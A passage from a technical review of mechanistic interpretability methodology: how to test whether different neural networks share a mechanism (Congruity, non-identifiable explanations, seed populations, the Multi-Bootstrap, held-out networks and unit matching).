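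Real networks rarely fit an algorithm exactly, so the formal version uses a distance between interpretations. Each implementation of either interpretation lies some distance from the nearest implementation of the other, and the largest of these distances is the distance between the two interpretations (the Hausdorff distance). The interpretations are approximately equivalent if it is below a chosen ε.

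The criterion only works at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if the level can vary freely, any two networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent. At the coarsest level, each network is a single box that takes the input and returns the output, so the two are identical. A and C use the same mechanism at that level, but not at the level of hidden units. The level also matters in practice. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports one shared solution across architectures and seeds, but it looks at the geometry of whole representations and not only at individual features.

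### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their procedure, Congruity, takes two trained networks and a task as input.

1. Find components of each network that don't affect its performance on the task. Altering or ablating them should leave the interpretation unchanged, so each altered copy counts as another implementation. Draw two such variants of each network: G₁ and G₁* from the first, G₂ and G₂* from the second.
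2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure the distance between two variants as the error that remains after the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, using the worse of the two directions.
4. Give one point if G₁ is at least as close to G₁* as it is to G₂. Give another if G₂ is at least as close to G₂* as it is to G₁.
5. Repeat for n rounds, add up the points to get s, and return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

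If the two networks share an interpretation, G₂ is in effect another variant of the first network. Each comparison is then a coin flip, so the average score is one point per round and congruity is close to 1. If the interpretations differ, each variant should be closer to its sibling, which gives two points per round and a congruity of 0.

Here is a run of four rounds with invented distances.

| Round | G₁ to G₁* | G₂ to G₂* | G₁ to G₂ | Points |
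|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1 |

The total is 5, so s/n is 1.25 and congruity is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the distance from G₁ to G₂ had been 0.90 in every round, all eight comparisons would have added a point, and congruity would have been 0.

Combining the two comparisons into one score can hide a difference between the networks. Suppose the first network's variants are always 0.1 apart, the second network's are always 0.9 apart, and G₁ is always 0.5 from G₂. The first comparison then adds a point every round and the second never does, so the average is one point per round and congruity is a perfect 1, even though the first network's variants form a tight cluster that G₂ always falls outside. Researchers should therefore report the two comparisons separately.

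Sun and Toneva also offer a mathematical link between representations and interpretations. Their upper bound on the distance between two interpretations includes the spread of each one's implementations, so it says little about an interpretation abstract enough to cover very different networks. Their lower bound is

ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here the two interpretations are within ε of each other, and d is the distance between the two networks' representations. δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors left when linear maps translate between each network's layers and its output. Δ is the most the two networks' outputs can differ, and L limits how much a change in the circuit can change the representations. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, d is never larger than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator is never positive, so the bound as stated can't show that two interpretations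 differ. The case for using Congruity to detect differences rests mainly on experiments.

### How Congruity performed

Sun and Toneva's first experiment used networks into which they had built known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of their six algorithms sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether all the gaps between neighbours are equal or whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no duplicates must be a permutation.

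They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it with two to six layers and two to eight heads, under a constraint meant to preserve the algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them.

Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group, compared with 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the duplicate-finding ones. Sun and Toneva suggest that the score can therefore measure degrees of similarity. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide whether 0.43 counts as "the same". "Sort the list, then check it" describes all four sorting algorithms, but a more detailed description would distinguish between them.

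The second experiment used GPT-2 and Pythia language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model given "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a book to" should continue with "Tom". Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes, so Sun and Toneva had a known answer to check against. They made ten variants of each model by ablating attention heads outside the known circuit. They ablated a head by replacing its output with the output it gives when the two names in the sentence are swapped.

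Average congruity, measured on 200 sentences, was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than expected. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that these models may have similar heads for copying the right name to the output.

These scores agree with the earlier studies, which found shared circuits within model families but not across them. That agreement doesn't show that the mechanism caused the scores. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architectural details, so a score that picked up only those differences could have produced the same pattern. A more demanding test would include two models from the same family that use different circuits, or two from different families that use the same circuit.

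The permutation experiment helps a little here because its variants differed widely in size. But those variants were newly trained networks, whereas the variants in the language-model experiment were existing networks with parts ablated, so success with the first method doesn't validate the second.

A third experiment compared how GPT-2 names a word's part of speech, given some examples, with how it does ordinary next-token prediction. Sun and Toneva expected the two tasks to overlap most where the next token depends mainly on grammar. Congruity across all tokens, the control, was 0.48. Articles and prepositions scored about the same. Sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets or quotation marks scored higher, with medium effect sizes, while the effects for general punctuation and opening brackets were small.

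The order roughly matches the prediction. However, the control score of 0.48 is higher than the score of 0.43 among algorithms that all begin by sorting a list. The same congruity score can evidently mean different things in different experiments, so researchers need a control from the same experiment to interpret it.

### Is an interpretation really unnecessary?

Sun and Toneva describe Congruity as a way to find out whether two models share an interpretation without interpreting either. In their slides for the same work, they use the more cautious phrase "without having to fully interpret either one", which fits the language-model experiment better. To generate variants in that experiment, they had to know which heads the circuit contained, and they relied on circuits that other researchers had already mapped.

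Sun and Toneva reasonably reply that a map of the important heads isn't an account of what those heads compute, and that nobody had to write down an algorithm to run Congruity. They also point out that the method doesn't strictly need a circuit, only some components that are individually unimportant, which take much less work to identify than a minimal circuit. If this works on a task whose circuit nobody has studied, it could save a lot of effort. For indirect-object identification, they conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M would have been enough to understand Pythia-2.8b. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the score recovers a known answer with the help of known circuits.

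Even with methods that need less compute, the procedure assumes that ablating a component without changing the output also leaves the interpretation unchanged. This assumption can fail when a classifier reaches its answer by two separate routes, either of which would be enough. Ablating one route doesn't change the output, but the variant now uses only the other algorithm. A researcher therefore needs to know something about the interpretation to tell whether an ablation preserves it. Sun and Toneva accept a related point, that the choice of interventions determines the level at which Congruity compares two networks. They also accept that finding two networks equivalent doesn't reveal their shared interpretation.

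### One network, many valid explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations of the same behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively, and found them almost everywhere. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters can take only one setting given the data. A mechanistic explanation would be identifiable if no other explanation of the same behaviour could pass the field's tests.

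The paper's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The paper applies the two usual ways of explaining a network to this example.

The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They enumerated the possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that had perfect accuracy. They then assigned each unit in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the unit's activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

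The other approach was to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. They tested two formulas for XOR, with inputs p and q:

- (p or q) and not (p and q)
- (p and not q) or (q and not p)

We can test whether some units carry "p or q" by swapping values between runs. With p true and q false, the first formula gives true, but it gives false if we set "p or q" to false, its value when both inputs are false. To do the same in the network, we copy the units' activations from a run with both inputs false into the run with p true and q false. If the units carry "p or q", the network's answer should also change to false. A mapping from formula to network is perfect if every swap of this kind has the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each formula, so by this strict causal test the same network computes XOR in two different ways.

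Many of these explanations differ only in where in the network they place an algorithm, which matters less for some purposes than a difference in the algorithm itself. XOR is also a very small example, with only four combinations of true and false inputs, so its behaviour places few constraints on the explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four.

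Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping that couldn't be extended. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

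Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which are three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these. They acknowledge that transformers trained on large, varied datasets may behave differently but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

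This undermines a common way of comparing networks. Suppose one researcher finds the first XOR formula in one network, another finds the second formula in a second network, and they conclude that the mechanisms differ. Each network may admit both formulas, and the results may differ only because each researcher stopped looking after finding one. If they had found the same formula in both networks, they would have shown only that the networks share at least one valid explanation. The networks might still differ in all their other valid explanations.

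A partial safeguard is to run the search twice on the same network with different seeds and use the agreement between the results as a baseline. If the two searches agree on 60 per cent of components, 60 per cent agreement between two networks is no evidence that they differ.

Sun and Toneva cite this work as a reason to compare whole sets of implementations. Their definition handles a network that implements two algorithms better, because it counts the algorithms as equivalent only if they share every implementation. Congruity, however, starts from one trained network and a chosen set of ablations. If that network implements two algorithms, the procedure doesn't establish which algorithm's implementations it is sampling.

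Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling what the network does. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but give the same predictions. For those who want uniqueness, they suggest stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out, though they doubt any single measure will be enough.

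The pragmatic reply is convincing when the purpose is clear. It also implies that "the same mechanism" can mean different things for different purposes, as long as the researcher states the purpose.

### Choosing a criterion

For a claim about behaviour, the functional axis is usually enough. To predict that a retrained model will still repeat names from earlier in a text, we need to know that it has heads that do this and that ablating them removes the ability. Which layer the heads are in and how many other explanations fit matter little. The claim must still state the range of inputs it covers, since A and C diverge in extreme cold.

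Editing a model requires more, because an edit acts on a particular component and affects everything that depends on it. Adding 1 to the first unit's outgoing weight raises the penalty for a room two degrees too warm from 6 to 8 in both A and C, and leaves the penalties for cold rooms unchanged. Doubling the second unit's outgoing weight in A raises the penalty for a room two degrees too cold from 2 to 4 and does nothing else, but in C it changes the penalties for both the warm and the cold room to −6. A claim that an edit transfers should therefore be based on functional and relational matches, with the components located separately in each network. The most direct test is to make the edit in several networks and measure the side effects as well as the intended change. Non-identifiability is a practical problem here, because one valid circuit may take over when an edit disables another.

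For scientific understanding, interpretive equivalence at a stated level of detail is closest to what researchers usually mean by a shared mechanism. Congruity can suggest which pairs of networks to examine more closely, but there is too little evidence so far for a high score to settle the question. Agreement on Trott's other axes would strengthen the case, particularly where the definition of the mechanism doesn't already guarantee it. The pragmatic reply also helps least here. A researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm behind a behaviour has to test rival algorithms on the same networks and report any that also pass.

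## Choosing the networks and measuring how far a result extends

Once researchers have decided what counts as the same mechanism, how far a finding extends depends on which networks they examine. Training many networks is expensive, and the networks that are free to download are a poor sample.

### Populations built for comparison

A few groups have trained sets of networks so that others can compare them. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words in a text. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained its 12-layer version 25 times on books and English Wikipedia, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 TPU-hours, so the full set took about 43,000 TPU-hours. The original BERT had slightly different data and a slightly different training schedule,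 so it doesn't belong to this set. It scores higher than all 25 on one benchmark and lower than all 25 on another.

The extra Pythia seeds that Trott used come from a similar set, PolyPythias. According to *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), the set has ten independently trained networks at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

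Researchers can study many more networks when each one is smaller. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (*Model Zoos*, 2022) released 50,360 image classifiers, the smallest with about 2,500 parameters. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. All 270, plus some LSTMs for comparison, took about 25 hours of computing on H100 chips.

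| Population | Networks | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | Initial weights and data order | The rest of the recipe |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes | Seed within a size, number of parameters between sizes | Within a size, everything except the seed |
| Model Zoos, seed sets | 1,000 per set | Seed | The rest of the recipe |
| Model Zoos, grid sets | 10 per combination of settings | Seed, initialisation method, activation function, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, dropout | Architecture apart from the activation function, and image data |
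| Bracket classifiers | 270 | Depth, heads per layer, weight decay, initial weights, data order | Set of training strings, learning rate |

The grid sets come in two versions. One draws new seeds for each combination of settings, and the other reuses seeds 1 to 10 for all of them. Reusing seeds makes it easier to isolate the effect of a setting, but networks that share a seed and an initialisation method start from the same weights. Schürholt and colleagues warn that such networks may train along similar paths at first, so a researcher shouldn't count them as independent.

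### Why public models are a poor sample

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than a million of them, but most public models are modified copies of other public models. If a researcher downloaded a hundred and counted how many have a particular circuit, many of the hundred could derive from the same original. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, group models into model trees, each containing one original model and everything fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate models. They report that fewer than 20 trees cover most models on the site. In their more detailed count of about 250,000 models with known pretraining, 20 trees cover 50 per cent, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models each cover over 70 per cent.

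If a hundred downloaded models descend from four originals and inherited the circuit from them, the researcher has only four independent observations. Even those four aren't a random sample of what one training recipe produces, because their developers probably chose different data and architectures and released only models that worked well enough.

Horwitz and colleagues also measured how shared ancestry affects what can be predicted from a network's weights. They trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers, each network on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. In one population, every network started from the same weights, pretrained for a single pass through data from other classes. In the other, each network started from its own random weights. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from a network's weights which classes it had learned. It was 84 per cent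 accurate with the shared start and 50 per cent, or chance, without it.

This experiment didn't involve circuits, but it gives a reason to distrust matches between related models. A method that lines up the weights of two fine-tuned models may succeed because both began as the same network, and fail on two that began as different networks. Models with the same architecture can belong to different trees. Model trees are still the right population for testing some claims, such as that a circuit survives fine-tuning.

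### Crossing architecture, data and seed

Networks that differ only in their random seeds are suitable for testing a claim about one training recipe. Bethard argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) that they are unsuitable for comparing architectures, because an architecture's family includes networks trained with every setting of the learning rate, regularisation and other hyperparameters. Varying only the seed gives "a small biased slice of the family". Bethard surveyed 85 language-processing papers and found 24 that compared performance this way and another 24 that used a single fixed seed.

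The Model Zoos show that networks differing only in seed can cover little of the variation in a model family. For handwritten digits, such networks had a mean accuracy of 91.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. In the set that varied settings over a grid as well as seeds, the mean was 79.9 per cent and the standard deviation 30.7 points. Some of that spread comes from settings under which training hardly worked. A researcher may reasonably exclude those networks, but should then state that the claim covers only networks that learned the task.

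A researcher who varies everything at once can't tell what caused a difference, as the comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia showed. To find the cause, the researcher can use a factorial design, training every architecture on every dataset with several seeds for each combination. Here are invented counts of networks that contain some circuit.

| | Data X | Data Y |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
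| Architecture 2 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Someone who trained only architecture 1 on data X and architecture 2 on data Y would see the result in 2 of 10 networks against 8 of 10, and might attribute the difference to the architecture. In the full table, changing the data adds seven networks for one architecture and five for the other, while changing the architecture shifts the count by only one on either dataset. If architecture 2 had scored 3 of 10 on both datasets, the data would matter only for architecture 1. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that neither factor alone explains the result.

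Li and colleagues used such a design for their bracket classifiers. They trained 270 networks, covering every combination of three depths, two numbers of heads per layer, three strengths of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training), five sets of initial weights and three data orders. Each training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest. To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest. A network that only counts brackets accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

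Every network scored at least 99 per cent on strings like those in training, but their answers to the test strings varied widely. Depth had a large effect. Of the 66 networks that accepted every test string, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. The number of heads per layer had no detectable effect. Weight decay moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting, so a researcher who had studied only two-layer networks could have wrongly concluded that it favours nesting in general.

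The design also separates the effects of initial weights and data order, which a single seed usually controls together. Varying either one while holding the other fixed often changed accuracy on the test strings by ten points or more. The largest differences from either source were over 90 points.

Li and colleagues' comparison between architectures is less well controlled. All the LSTMs scored above 60 per cent on the test strings, whereas many transformers scored near zero, which they attribute to the LSTM's inductive bias. Earlier studies support this explanation. But the LSTMs in this experiment had about 250,000 parameters and the transformers between 53,000 and 153,000, so the experiment alone can't rule out an effect of size.

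### How far seeds diverge

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how differently two Pythia networks predict the next token when only their seeds differ. If p and q are the two networks' probabilities for each possible token s, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. If one network gives two candidate tokens 50 per cent each and the other gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of networks and 4,662 tokens of text, using five of the ten seeds at each size.

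Up to about training step 16, the networks all give nearly equal probability to every token. They then become much more similar until about step 256, as they learn how common each token is, and diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as they start to use context. After that, the larger networks slowly become more similar again, while the smallest end up roughly as far apart as they began. Error on the text falls throughout, so networks can all get better at a task while growing less alike.

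Agreement between networks trained from different seeds also depends on the text. By the end of training, the networks are close on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but further apart on rare tokens than they were before training. A test set full of common words will therefore make a family look more uniform than it is. The training step also matters. Two networks at step 256 may agree only because neither has learned to use context yet.

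An average divergence doesn't reveal whether networks spread out evenly or fall into groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough networks to see the whole distribution. In one experiment, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results had two peaks, with some networks handling the longer numbers well, others failing almost completely, and few in between.

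As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trains one network per size would probably see the jump and conclude that the ability appears at a particular size. Zhao and colleagues found that the size at which an ability seems to appear can depend on the seed. There was also a real minimum depth, since one-layer networks never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were.

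The same pattern appeared in networks trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb always produced the same question as the grammatical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The test used sentences where the two rules give different results. Across 80 seeds at each depth, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70 per cent accuracy. Most six-layer networks followed the grammatical rule perfectly, but some moved the first auxiliary and scored zero, so the mean accuracy at that depth may not match that of any individual network.

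Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in larger language models, though the evidence is weaker. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, re-randomised the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, the smaller models split into a group that learned the answer format and a group that never did, while the larger models all learned it. However, the 80 copies shared most of their initial weights. The larger model also trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

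A scoring rule that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can produce two peaks. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the networks' task losses, which change smoothly, and still found separate groups. The ordinary language-modelling loss formed one smooth peak, so a researcher can't rely on it to tell which group a network belongs to. A small sample can miss a mechanism. If 30 per cent of seeds learn it, a researcher who trains three networks has a 34 per cent chance of seeing it in none of them.

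### The Multi-Bootstrap

Suppose a researcher ablates the noun phrase heads in several networks and records how often this turns a right answer into a wrong one. The result depends on which seeds and test sentences the researcher happened to use. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both.

Let ℓ(x, y, fₛ) be the score of the network with seed s on a test item x with correct answer y, and let L(s) be that network's average score over all the items that could have been in the test. The quantity to estimate is the average of L over all seeds,

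θ = E[L(S)]

With nₛ networks and nₓ test items, the estimate is the plain average of all the observed scores:

θ̂ = (1/nₛ) Σⱼ (1/nₓ) Σᵢ ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, f_Sⱼ)

The bootstrap estimates the error in θ̂ by treating the sample as if it were the population. It draws nₛ seeds with replacement from the observed seeds and, separately, nₓ items with replacement from the observed test items. It then recomputes the average from these draws to get θ̂*. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of θ̂* − θ̂ approximates the spread of the real error, θ̂ − θ.

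Here is one repetition with invented scores, where 1 means that ablating the heads turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Seed 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Seed 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The estimate θ̂ is 0.50. Suppose the procedure draws seeds 1, 1 and 3, and items 1, 2, 2 and 4. On those items, seed 1 scores 1 each time it is drawn and seed 3 scores 0.25, so θ̂* is 0.75 and the error is +0.25. If the middle 95 per cent of such errors ran from −0.25 to +0.30, the interval for θ would run from 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 to 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. Three seeds are far too few in practice. Sellam and colleagues prove that the approximation works when there are many seeds and many items. If each network also has several fine-tuning runs, they average over those runs first.

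Comparisons come in two designs. In a paired design, each network has a counterpart that started as the same network, such as the same weights with a head ablated. Every repetition uses the same redrawn seeds and items for both, so differences between seeds that affect both versions equally cancel out. In an unpaired design, the two groups come from separate training runs. Each repetition still uses the same items for both groups but draws their seeds separately. Comparing two sizes of Pythia is unpaired even if the seed numbers match, because, as Zhao and colleagues note, one seed gives unrelated initial weights at different sizes. (If only one copy of the comparison model exists, such as the original BERT, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the group and reporting where the single model falls, without claiming anything about that model's own recipe.)

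To test whether an intervention lowers a score, the researcher counts the repetitions in which it didn't. That fraction is the p-value.

Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. For each of the 60 occupations in the test sentences, they measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the system's answers. They then correlated these effects with the share of women in each job in the United States. A correlation of zero would mean no bias of this kind. Their intervention was to train on text with gendered pronouns swapped at random.

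Each of the 25 MultiBERTs first received an extra 50,000 training steps on the altered text, so the before-and-after comparison was paired. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy hardly changed. Correlations for individual networks ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the intervention and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. A researcher who compared only one network from each group could easily have concluded that the intervention made the bias worse.

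They then trained 25 new networks on the altered text from the start, to see whether this worked better than the extra steps. In this unpaired comparison, the average correlation was 0.192, against 0.256 for the networks with extra steps. The p-value depended heavily on what they resampled.

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |

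Resampling only the seeds answers a narrower question, whether new networks would show the difference on these same 60 occupations. Resampling only the occupations tests whether these 50 networks would show it on other jobs. The claim that most readers would take away, that full training reduces bias more, needs both, and the evidence for it is weak. A circuit study that reports a tiny p-value from thousands of prompts on one network has the same problem, since it has accounted only for the choice of prompts. (The proof covers scores that are averages over items, which a correlation isn't. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for many other measures.)

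The Multi-Bootstrap estimates an average, so on its own it is poorly suited to populations of networks whose results form two peaks. An average effect of 0.5 could mean that ablation does moderate damage in every network, or severe damage in half of them and none in the rest. Researchers therefore need to count the affected networks before claiming how many share a mechanism.

### From a count to a frequency

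If a researcher finds a circuit in all nine networks they examine, the bootstrap is no help, because every redrawn sample will also have nine out of nine. There is a simpler calculation. If a fraction q of the population has the circuit, the chance that n independent networks all have it is qⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent bound is the value of q at which this chance is 5 per cent:

q = 0.05^(1/n)

If a result holds in all nine networks tested, the lower bound on its true frequency is about 72 per cent. At any lower frequency, all nine networks would show the result less than one time in twenty. If it holds in all 25 of 25 networks, the bound is about 89 per cent.

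| Networks with the circuit | Lower bound on frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 8 of 9 | 57% |
| 25 of 25 | 89% |
| 24 of 25 | 82% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

When some runs are exceptions, the lower bound is the lowest q that would still give at least the observed number of successes 5 per cent of the time. One exception in nine runs lowers the bound by 15 percentage points. Reaching a bound of 95 per cent for BERT would take 59 runs without an exception, or about 102,000 TPU-hours at the compute used per MultiBERTs run.

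Nine is a realistic number of networks to test, as in the case of the noun phrase heads from Pythia-14m. PolyPythias has ten networks of that size, but the one in which the researcher found the heads can't count as evidence that they are common, because there would have been nothing to report if it had lacked them.

The formula also assumes that the networks are independent. If a hundred independent networks all have a circuit, the bound is 97 per cent. If the hundred are instead fine-tuned copies of four originals and inherited the circuit from them, the calculation should use four, and the bound is 47 per cent. Even that bound holds only if the four were drawn at random from a population the researcher can name.

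The calculation also assumes that every detection is correct. A loose criterion may find a "circuit" in any network, and *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible-looking interpretations of networks that had never been trained. An easy check is to apply the criterion to randomly initialised copies of the architecture. If most of those pass too, detecting the circuit in nine out of nine trained networks is weak evidence about what training produces.

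### Testing on held-out networks

Fixing the criterion in advance helps only if the researcher also sets some networks aside while building the explanation. If the researcher revises the explanation because of a held-out network, that network can no longer test the revised version. With ten networks, building the explanation on three and testing it on seven produces a more reliable explanation than building on one and testing on nine, but lowers the best possible bound from 72 to 65 per cent.

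Related networks have to be on the same side of the split between training and test sets. Schürholt and colleagues saved each network after every pass through the data and kept all the saved versions from one run together, since otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of networks already seen in training. For public models, the same reasoning means holding out whole trees of models descended from a common base model.

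Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers illustrate what a held-out test can establish. The researchers asked whether someone could look inside a network while it processes ordinary strings and predict which rule it will follow on strings where the rules disagree. They looked at attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. A position violates nesting if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention to every violating position is above some threshold and its attention to every other position is below it, or the reverse. Attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 to the four brackets would qualify. They called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings.

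They predicted that a network with such a head would check nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings. But 32 per cent of the networks that rejected most test strings had no hierarchical head, so looking for the head would miss them.

The held-out tests compared three predictors: the presence of a hierarchical head, a statistical model using general measurements of attention, and a model given only the network's depth, width and weight decay. Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing gives 0.5.

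| Predictor | 120 random networks held out | One combination of depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention measurements | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the networks' internals predicted the rule less well than their settings did. Almost every held-out network closely resembled some of the 150 used for fitting, and depth and weight decay largely determine the rule. When Li and colleagues held out all 30 networks with one combination of depth and weight decay, the settings became nearly useless for predicting the rule.

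That collapse is not very surprising, because the 30 networks differ only in width and seed, and width has no detectable effect, so a predictor that uses only settings has almost no information to tell them apart. The 0.73 is more informative, because networks with the same depth and weight decay can still follow different rules, and the head helps to distinguish them even for a combination that was absent when the other predictors were fitted. However, the people who defined the head had studied this population, so the held-out networks may not have been entirely new to them. A stricter test would use new networks trained after the definition was fixed.

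Li and colleagues also tried the approach on 79 networks that turn statements into questions, looking for a head that attends to the main auxiliary verb. The score on held-out networks was 0.76. These networks shared the same training settings and differed essentially only in seed, so the prediction couldn't have come from knowing the settings.

An attention head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule may not implement that rule. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention in the bracket classifiers with equal attention to every earlier position, networks with one type of hierarchical head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. Networks with another type got better, so their attention had been interfering with the rule that the head predicted. In the question task, ablating the relevant heads made almost no difference.

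On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered the bracket classifiers' accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and this effect correlated only weakly with the effect on the test strings. A researcher who ablated the heads only on data like the training data could have dismissed them as irrelevant in nearly every network. To claim that a family of networks uses a head to apply a rule, a researcher therefore needs to ablate it in held-out networks, on inputs where the competing rules give different answers.

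## Matching neurons, heads and features between networks

To count how many networks contain a noun phrase head, a researcher has to find that head's counterpart in each new network without knowing its location. Matching procedures find candidates by comparing either units' behavior on the same inputs or their weights. Different procedures can give completely different matches for the same two networks, and some return a match even when no real counterpart exists.

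### What each procedure permits

Many procedures start by running both networks on the same inputs and calculating the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other. Correlation ignores differences in scale and offset. Here are the correlations between thermostat instances A and C, for rooms that are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees from the target.

| | C's first unit | C's second unit |
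|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| A's second unit | −0.56 | −0.88 |

*Best match* pairs each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlates with most strongly. Both of C's units match A's first unit, with an average correlation of 0.94. If we match A's units to C's instead, A's second unit has no good counterpart and the average falls to 0.22.

*One-to-one assignment* gives each unit a different counterpart. Two layers of n units have n! possible pairings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the highest total without trying them all. Here it pairs A's first unit with C's second and A's second with C's first, for a total of 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76. Since every unit must have a partner, keeping the only perfect pair would force the other two units together, for a total of just 1.00 + 0.56 = 1.56.

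It helps to set a minimum similarity for matches. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) keep only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7, then look for the largest set of these pairs in which no unit appears twice. In our example, that set has one pair. They also use a stricter rule that rejects a pair if either member has another partner above the threshold. This rule leaves no pairs in our example. The share of C's units with a match in A is 100, 50 or 0 per cent, depending on the rule.

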